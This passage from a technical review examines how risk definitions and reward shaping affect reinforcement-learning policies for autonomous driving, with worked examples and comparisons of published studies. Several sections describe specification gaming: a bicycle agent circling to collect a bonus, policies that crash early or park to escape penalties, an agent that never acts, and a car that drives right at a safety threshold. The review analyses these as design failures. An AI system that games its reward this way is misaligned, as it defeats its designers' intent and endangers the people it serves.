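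The second is the fuzzy safety model, which Mattas and colleagues developed at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It first checks whether the other vehicle's sideways movement threatens the car's path. According to *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the model brakes only if all four conditions of this check hold. It then calculates two measures, each between 0 (safe) and 1 (unsafe).

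The proactive measure, PFS, asks whether the car could cope if the other vehicle braked as hard as possible. *Learning to Car-Follow Using an Inertia-Oriented Driving Technique* (2025), which uses it to score human drivers, describes it as a way to find tailgating that is unsafe but not immediately dangerous. It compares the gap, less a margin of 2 metres, with two distances:

d_safe = vτ + v²/(2b_comf) − w²/(2b_other) + 2

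d_unsafe = vτ + v²/(2b_max) − w²/(2b_other)

Here v is the car's speed, w is the other vehicle's speed, and τ is the reaction time. The car's comfortable and maximum decelerations are b_comf and b_max, and the other vehicle's maximum deceleration is b_other. PFS is 0 above the safe distance, 1 below the unsafe distance, and changes linearly in between.

The critical measure, CFS, assumes that the other vehicle keeps its speed, and it is 0 unless the car is faster. For a car at a steady speed, with u = v − w, the distances are

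d_safe = uτ + u²/(2b_comf)

d_unsafe = uτ + u²/(2b_max)

If the car is already slowing down, the calculation takes that into account.

While CFS is 0, the model brakes in proportion to PFS, up to a comfortable 4 m/s². Once CFS rises above 0, it brakes harder, up to 6 m/s². The table shows a car at 20 m/s behind a vehicle at 12 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and b_other set to 7 m/s².

| Gap | TTC | PFS | CFS | Braking that the model requests |
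|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 7.5 s | 0 | 0 | none |
| 50 m | 6.3 s | 0.47 | 0 | 1.9 m/s² |
| 30 m | 3.8 s | 1 | 0 | 4 m/s² |
| 13 m | 1.6 s | 1 | 0.38 | 4.8 m/s² |
| 11 m | 1.4 s | 1 | 1 | 6 m/s² |

At 50 and 30 metres, no collision is imminent and the threshold model would not brake. The fuzzy model already slows down, so it will rarely reach the last two rows unless the other vehicle cuts in that close. At 11 metres, a model driver who has not yet begun to react can't avoid contact if the other vehicle keeps its speed. CFS = 1 therefore means that a collision is inevitable for a driver with a 0.75-second delay, brakes limited to 6 m/s² and no steering. A car that reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² needs a gap of only 4.8 metres, so the regulation's guidance could class a crash as unpreventable when the automated car could have prevented it. Unlike a safety critic's estimates,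 both measures are independent of the policy that is driving.

Olleja and colleagues tested the two models on 38 near-crashes from an American study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers. In each, a slower vehicle cut in and the driver avoided it by braking. They removed the driver's braking from the recording, kept the car at its previous speed and used each model to control when the car braked.

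One model, evidently the threshold model, which waits for TTC to fall below two seconds, generally braked later than the human drivers had and crashed in three of the 38 events. The other, evidently the fuzzy model, generally braked much earlier, possibly because it was too sensitive to small sideways movements. The human drivers avoided a crash in all 38 events, so a regulator who relied on the later-braking model would have excused an automated car for three crashes that ordinary drivers prevented. Relying on the earlier-braking model can cause the opposite error. If that model avoids a crash only because it brakes for drifting that careful drivers ignore, the regulator will expect an automated car to prevent crashes that those drivers would not.

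## How the choice of risk definition changes the learned policy

A risk measure that warns too late or too early gives a wrong assessment of a recorded drive. If an engineer adds the same measure to a reward function, it can also change how the car drives. Depending on its mathematical form, the added term may only help the policy learn sooner what it would have learned from the collision penalty anyway, or it may train the policy toward a different goal.

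### Risk terms that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one form of reward shaping is harmless. The designer chooses a function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to every state. On each step from a state s to the next state s′, training adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the ordinary reward. Whatever function the designer chooses, the best policy with this term is also the best policy without it.

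For example, let Φ be −1 in every state with a time to collision (TTC) below three seconds and 0 elsewhere, with a discount factor of 0.99. The policy then loses 0.99 points when it enters the short-TTC zone, gains 0.01 for each further step inside it, and gains 1 when it leaves. The policy gets immediate feedback when the TTC becomes short, but with discounting, these amounts add up to exactly zero however long the car stays in the zone.

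This works for any potential, because each step subtracts what the step before it added. Over a drive of n steps, only the two ends remain:

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The policy does not affect the starting state s₀, so if the potential of the last state is zero, the total is the same for every policy.

Klassen (2016) goes through the proof in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the paper. Subtracting Φ(s) from the best policy's action values Q(s, a) gives the optimal action values for the problem with the added term. Since Φ(s) depends only on the state, the subtraction changes the value of every action in that state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. The value of any other policy also shifts by this amount, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

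Klassen adds that the ideal potential is the optimal policy's value function. With that potential, the optimal values in the shaped problem would all be zero, which makes the problem easy to learn. A good potential therefore estimates in advance what a crash-only policy has to learn from its crashes. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with this kind of shaping makes the same updates as one that starts with the potential added to its initial Q-values.

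Crashes need special care because they end the drive. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a final state must have zero potential, because no later step can cancel it. Suppose the potential just before contact is −20 and the collision penalty is 30. If the collision state has zero potential, the final step gives −30 + 20 = −10 points, because the car has already lost the other 20 on its way into danger. If the designer instead leaves the potential at −20 in the collision state, a crash costs about 20 points more in total, which effectively increases the collision penalty.

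Some designers accept a possible change in the optimal policy in exchange for faster learning. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers tasks that give a reward only for reaching the goal. If every final state has zero potential, all attempts that miss the goal have the same return, however close they came. The paper therefore keeps non-zero potentials in final states and gives up the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

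Potential-based shaping may help more by making rewards easier to tune than by speeding up learning. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared it with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found that it sped up learning only marginally, but that the results depended much less on the size of the shaping terms.

The original theorem assumes a fixed potential, whereas a learned risk estimate such as a safety critic changes during training. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes several extensions. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that potentials that vary with time also preserve the best policy. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any reward term to potential form, but Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that the conversion can change the best policy, and proposed shrinking the extra term during training until it disappears.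 Bahrpeyma's 2026 review of shaping signals that change during training, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes the relationship between the signal's speed of adaptation and the learner's stability as unresolved.

### Why an ordinary risk penalty changes the goal

The usual TTC or distance penalty subtracts points on every step below a threshold and never adds them back, so its total, unlike that of a potential-based reward, depends on how long the car stays below the threshold. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse, that any added reward without the potential form may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the problem. A TTC penalty can still be harmless in a particular setting, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

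Klassen illustrates the problem with a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and earns 100 for reaching a goal. A designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. One step forward and one step back now earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so the bicycle scores more by going round in circles forever than by reaching the goal. In potential form, the bonus also subtracts 3 points for each step back, so the same loop loses 2 points. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm's simulated bicycle earned reward for riding towards the goal but lost none for riding away, and it circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

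A TTC penalty does something similar in the stalled-lorry example. Suppose the car starts 60 metres from the lorry and earns 1 point per step at 20 m/s and proportionally less at lower speeds, with ten steps a second and a discount factor of 0.99. If it holds its speed until it is 25 metres away and then brakes fully, it collects about 25.7 points. If it slows down so that its TTC never falls below three seconds, it collects about 23.1, because it makes the same progress later and the points are discounted more, so late braking is better without a risk term.

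If the reward also subtracts 0.1 points for every step with a TTC below three seconds, the late braker loses about 3.5 points, because it spends its whole 4.25-second approach below that threshold. Its total falls to 22.2. The slower approach loses nothing and now scores higher, although neither car crashes. The potential-based version of the same penalty would leave both totals unchanged.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the engineer wants. The theorem assumes the original reward is correct. If that reward covers only progress and contact, a potential-based term helps the policy learn sooner to brake at the last possible moment. An engineer who wants the car to keep a margin regardless of the collision penalty has to change the goal. Knox and colleagues' warnings about shaping apply to designers who change the goal without noticing.

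### The same approach under different definitions

We can apply three safety rules to the lorry example. The car starts 60 metres away at 20 m/s, can brake at 8 m/s² and gets a reward for progress, so it drives as fast as the rule permits. These idealised calculations assume that training finds the best policy exactly, that the car can change its deceleration instantly, and that it has no room to steer and no penalty for discomfort.

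When only contact is penalised, the car starts braking only when 25 metres remain. A second rule keeps the time to collision (TTC) at three seconds or more, which limits the car's speed in metres per second to a third of the gap in metres. A third rule requires that the car always be able to stop by braking at 4 m/s², half its maximum deceleration.

| Safety rule | Starts braking at | Hardest braking | Time from 60 m to 2 m | If it reacts 0.2 s late | If the brakes manage only 4 m/s² |
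|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no contact | 25 m | 8 m/s² | 3.5 s | hits the lorry at 8 m/s | hits the lorry at 14 m/s |
| TTC of at least 3 s | 60 m | 6.7 m/s² | 10.2 s | no contact | no contact |
| can stop at 4 m/s² | 50 m | 4 m/s² | 4.5 s | stops by braking at 4.3 m/s² | stops just in time |

The TTC rule makes the car brake hardest when it has the most room. At 60 metres the limit is exactly 20 m/s, so the car has to brake at 6.7 m/s² straight away. The gap then shrinks as 60e^(−t/3), and the car's speed falls in proportion. After 5.4 seconds the car is 10 metres from the lorry and moving at 3.3 m/s, and at two metres it is moving at 0.7 m/s. Under the 4 m/s² rule, the car brakes steadily and stops in five seconds.

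The rules also differ at other speeds. A car that waits until its TTC is three seconds has to start braking at v/3. Above 24 m/s that is more than 8 m/s², so the car breaks the rule unless it slows earlier. At 10 m/s, the TTC rule makes the car brake 30 metres away, although it could stop in about six. Under the 4 m/s² rule, it starts braking at 12.5 metres, and the required deceleration is the same at every speed.

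A policy penalized only for crashes can also learn to keep a safety margin if its training includes events that can lead to a crash. The Farama Foundation's *Rewards*, a documentation page for the simple driving simulations in highway-env, gives this reasoning. The highway-env developers don't want to reward a safe following distance directly. They expect the policy to learn one because the car in front could brake at any time.

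The size of the margin the policy learns then depends on the collision penalty and on how often faults occur in the simulator. If the car starts to brake four metres earlier, at 29 metres, a 0.2-second brake delay no longer causes a crash. Stopping four metres further back loses at most 2 points of progress, at half a point per metre. With a 30-point collision penalty and no discounting, the margin is certain to increase the expected total reward if the delay occurs in more than one approach in 15. With a 3,000-point penalty, that threshold falls to one in 1,500. If the simulated brakes always respond on time, no penalty makes the margin worthwhile.

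The definition also matters once a crash is unavoidable. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and is 20 metres from the lorry. It can brake fully and hit the lorry at 9 m/s after 1.4 seconds, or swerve without braking and hit a wall 30 metres ahead at 20 m/s after 1.5 seconds. The table compares a flat penalty of 30 points with a penalty of 1.5 points for each m/s of impact speed, using the same progress reward and discount factor as before.

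| Choice | Progress | Flat penalty, discounted | Total | Speed-scaled penalty, discounted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| brake and hit the lorry | 9.4 | 26.1 | −16.7 | 11.7 | −2.3 |
| swerve and hit the wall | 13.9 | 25.8 | −11.9 | 25.8 | −11.9 |

The flat penalty favours swerving into the wall over braking, because discounting slightly reduces the penalty for a later crash and the car covers another ten metres first. If there were no wall, discounting would happen to favour braking, because braking delays the crash by 0.4 seconds. The speed-scaled penalty favours braking in both cases.

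### Crashing early, standing still and driving at the threshold

A per-step risk penalty can add up to more than a one-time collision penalty. The policy can then score higher by crashing early to end the drive, or by not driving at all. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of x points on every step forever has a discounted total of 100x points. The next table assumes that driving earns 1 point per step for progress, that a parked car gets no risk penalty, and that a crash gets a 30-point penalty and ends the drive.

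| Terms on each step | Drive on | Stay parked | Crash at once | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| average risk penalty of 0.5 | 50 | 0 | −30 | drive |
| average risk penalty of 1.2 | −20 | 0 | −30 | park |
| risk penalty of 1.2, time penalty of 0.5 | −70 | −50 | −30 | crash |
| risk penalty of 1.2, survival reward of 1 | 80 | 100 | −30 | park |

In the second row, the car parks. A designer might add a time penalty to get it moving, but the policy would then crash. Raising the collision penalty above 50 points would stop the crashes, but the car would go back to parking. A survival reward, given at every step until the drive ends, also prevents the crashes but not the parking. In this example, only a smaller risk penalty or a larger progress reward makes driving the best choice. A potential-based term would cause neither failure, because its total is the same for every policy.

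The highway-env developers forbid negative rewards because an agent that finds no satisfactory way forward may prefer to cause a collision and end the episode. Most of their environments combine a speed reward with a collision penalty and rescale the result to between 0 and 1, so ending an episode early never increases the agent's total reward. Their parking task is an exception because it subtracts the distance to the parking space from the reward at every step.

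The justification for the rescaling on the same page is that adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. That holds only if the policy cannot change the episode's length. When a crash ends the drive, adding 1 point to every step makes an early crash up to 100 points worse relative to a full-length drive. This is how the rescaling prevents the failure.

*Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Harmonic Gradient for Safe and Efficient Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses a survival reward instead. The reward function subtracts points for deviating from the planned path, for steering and for discomfort, so a car could lose points throughout a drive. It adds 12 points per step to keep the policy from ending drives early. A collision loses 100 points, about the reward for nine steps of survival, while surviving forever earns 1,200. The policy therefore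 learns to avoid crashes mainly because a crash ends the survival reward. In 50 test scenarios covering 600 kilometres, the trained car had no collisions.

If the simulated car cannot change lanes, the separate safety costs in the same study are still very small when a crash becomes unavoidable. The car can brake at only 1.5 m/s², so at 10 m/s it needs 33 metres to stop. At that distance from a stationary obstacle, the two costs for the gap ahead add up to about 0.04, out of a maximum of 10.

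A threshold causes a different failure, because a policy rewarded for speed drives up to the limit, as it does with a safety filter. Suppose the threshold is a time to collision (TTC) of three seconds, and a car travels at 28 m/s, 24 metres behind a lorry at 20 m/s. Its TTC is exactly three seconds. If it keeps TTC at that value, the gap shrinks as 24e^(−t/3), and after ten seconds the car is 0.9 metres behind the lorry without having broken the rule. If the lorry then brakes hard and the car brakes equally hard 0.2 seconds later, they collide.

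Driving at the threshold is harmless if the threshold leaves enough room, as the 4 m/s² rule does for the stalled lorry. Otherwise, the engineer can add a headway limit or a penalty that grows gradually. Moving a threshold can have unexpected effects. Sanchez and colleagues' agents became more cautious at low and middle fear thresholds but took more risks at the highest.

### Comparisons in simulation

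An experiment can isolate the effect of a risk definition only if it changes the risk term and keeps the learning algorithm and training the same. The comparison by Abouelazm and colleagues came close to this, and found that adding a risk term reduced collisions but made more cars leave the road. Other studies changed more than one thing, and some measured success by the same quantity they had penalised in training.

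An early example, *Risk-Aware Reward Shaping of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), trained three standard algorithms, each with two reward functions, in a simple racing game. The input is an overhead view of the track, and the car has to stay on the track and avoid obstacles. The second reward function raised the penalty for a risky step, such as driving close to the edge, from 1 to 200 points. It also raised the bonus for reaching new parts of the track from 1 to 1.4 points and the maximum episode length from 700 to 1,200 steps. The penalty for hitting an obstacle was 600 points in both.

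The table gives totals over 1,000 test episodes, with the original reward first and the reshaped one second.

| Algorithm | Times off the track | Times near the edge | Seconds survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network (DQN) | 0 → 0 | 47 → 42 | 1,628 → 1,693 |
| Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) | 771 → 769 | 3,172 → 3,156 | 1,278 → 1,328 |
| Proximal policy optimization (PPO) | 721 → 5 | 5,323 → 3,177 | 1,654 → 3,706 |

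The DQN agent has the best safety counts, but Wu and colleagues found that with the reshaped reward it chose "no action" at every step, and they call its policy invalid. An agent that never drives can also have few risky moments, so a low count doesn't show that an agent drives carefully.

With the larger risk penalty, PPO braked much more often and went near the edge about 0.9 times per second survived, down from 3.2. However, the near-edge and off-track counts measure the behaviour that this penalty punishes, so a policy trained with it has an advantage on those counts. The study gives no separate count of obstacle collisions. The exploration bonus and episode length also changed, so the study can't show how much of the difference came from the penalty. DDPG's driving hardly changed, so the effect of the same reward depended heavily on the algorithm.

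### A constraint on the next few steps

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, compared a penalty for costs over a whole drive with a method that also checks the next five states. The cost is 1 for a collision or for leaving the lane. The long-term constraint limits the expected total cost. The short-term constraint requires the next five states to be "feasible", as defined by rules on speed, time to collision and heading. A network learns to predict whether those states will be feasible.

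Both constraints act as penalties during training and do not block actions as a filter would. Each has a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, that increases while the policy violates the constraint. The policy is trained to maximise its reward minus the weighted violations.

They trained in the MetaDrive simulator on 20 random road maps and tested on 20 new ones, in ten groups of 20 drives. They compared their method with eight others, five of which appear here. The last column is the average cost divided by the success rate, or the cost per completed drive.

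| Method | Drives completed | Cost per drive | Cost per completed drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 71% | 15.25 | 21.5 |
| PPO-Lag, long-term constraint | 63% | 2.56 | 4.1 |
| TRPO-Lag, long-term constraint | 27% | 1.57 | 5.8 |
| Feasible Actor-Critic | 68% | 3.29 | 4.8 |
| Exact Penalty Optimization (EPO) | 73% | 4.29 | 5.9 |
| both constraints | 91% | 1.31 | 1.4 |

PPO-Lag is the fairest comparison because it uses the same basic algorithm with only a long-term constraint. Adding the short-term constraint raised the completion rate by 28 percentage points and roughly halved the cost. The costs varied a lot between groups, with standard deviations of 0.89 and 1.02, so the difference in completion rate is the clearer result. TRPO-Lag had the second-lowest cost and would look safer than PPO-Lag by that measure alone, but it finished barely a quarter of its drives.

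The reported cost exaggerates the constrained methods' advantage over plain PPO, because they were trained to reduce that cost and plain PPO was not. The comparison between PPO-Lag and the method with both constraints is fairer, since both were trained on it. The completion rate is a more independent measure, although every policy received 10 points for arriving.

Hu, Chen and colleagues also ran tests on four difficult road layouts, with 50 drives each. At roundabouts, their method completed 94 per cent of the drives at an average cost of 0.88, while EPO completed 72 per cent at a cost of 0.60. At intersections, their method completed 100 per cent at a cost of 0.64, and EPO completed 86 per cent at 0.46. They explain that their more cautious policy sometimes waits to give way, and other vehicles, which don't react sensibly, then run into it. EPO often left the lane to avoid other cars. A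 stricter definition of risk can therefore replace one kind of collision with another.

The experiment doesn't show which part of the definition matters, because no version used the short-term constraint alone or a different TTC rule. At the ten decisions a second of the earlier examples, the five-step window covers only half a second, while a car at MetaDrive's top speed of 80 km/h needs 2.8 seconds to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s². Any earlier warning has to come from the TTC rule.

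### Predicted risk with uncertainty

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, define risk as a prediction. Several networks predict the next state of the traffic and the cost of each action, where a collision or a red-light violation costs 1. The "game-theoretic" part is that the networks predict in rounds, with each round taking the previous one's predictions as input, to account for drivers who respond to each other. The risk of an action is

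f = 0.9 × predicted cost + 0.1 × uncertainty

with both quantities scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The uncertainty rises when the networks disagree, when the traffic itself is hard to predict, and when nearby cars travel at very different speeds. Training penalises a policy whose average risk exceeds 0.5, using a multiplier as in the previous study. A further network reduces the predicted distances to other cars when uncertainty is high, so the policy practises with smaller gaps than the prediction gives.

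The table shows the share of test drives that ended in a collision in two simulated city scenarios. The first has dense traffic and two sets of traffic lights. The second is a long route with junctions, a roundabout and a motorway.

| Method | Traffic lights | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent driver model, fixed rules | 3% | 32% |
| Soft actor-critic (SAC) | 26% | 24% |
| SAC with a cost constraint | 21% | 17% |
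| Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization | 16% | 19% |
| Fear-neuro-inspired reinforcement learning | 9% | 12% |
| Game-theoretic risk shaping | 3% | 5% |

These figures come from the paper's table of test results. The paper's text gives lower collision rates for the new method than the table does, 1 per cent at the traffic lights and under 1 per cent on the long route. The new method has a large advantage on the long route but none in an unprotected left turn in light traffic, where it collided in 2 per cent of drives and plain SAC in 1 per cent.

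The plain SAC baseline is a poor test of penalising only the collision. In these two scenarios, the reward at each step includes a fifth of the car's speed, so driving at 10 m/s adds 2 points per step, while a crash subtracts only 1. The reward also subtracts up to 0.69 points per step for distance from the goal. A car waiting at a red light far from its goal can therefore lose more in two steps than in a crash, which gives it an incentive to crash if doing so ends the drive. The 100 points for reaching the goal offset this incentive only if the policy has learned to get there.

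Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization, Thomas and colleagues' algorithm, is a better comparison. It uses a crash penalty from their lemma, and Hu, Hu and colleagues use a similar penalty. But the new method also changes the traffic prediction, the length of the look-ahead and the distances to other cars, so the difference in results doesn't isolate the effect of the risk term.

They also tested the method on the long route with some of these parts removed. In the last 200 training episodes, the complete method collided in 6 per cent of drives. Removing the rounds of prediction raised this rate by 5 percentage points, removing the adjusted distances raised it by 3.5, and removing both the rounds of prediction and the variable look-ahead raised it by 7.5. They did not remove the risk constraint itself or replace it with TTC, so these tests do not measure its contribution.

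The paper also reports a driving score that gives 80 per cent of its weight to successful drives and 20 per cent to speed. The training reward also includes speed, so the score favours policies that learned to earn that part of the reward. The published scores also don't match the formula. With a success rate of 74 per cent, SAC could score at most 0.79 even at the maximum speed, but the table lists 0.84. The collision and success rates are therefore more useful than the driving score.
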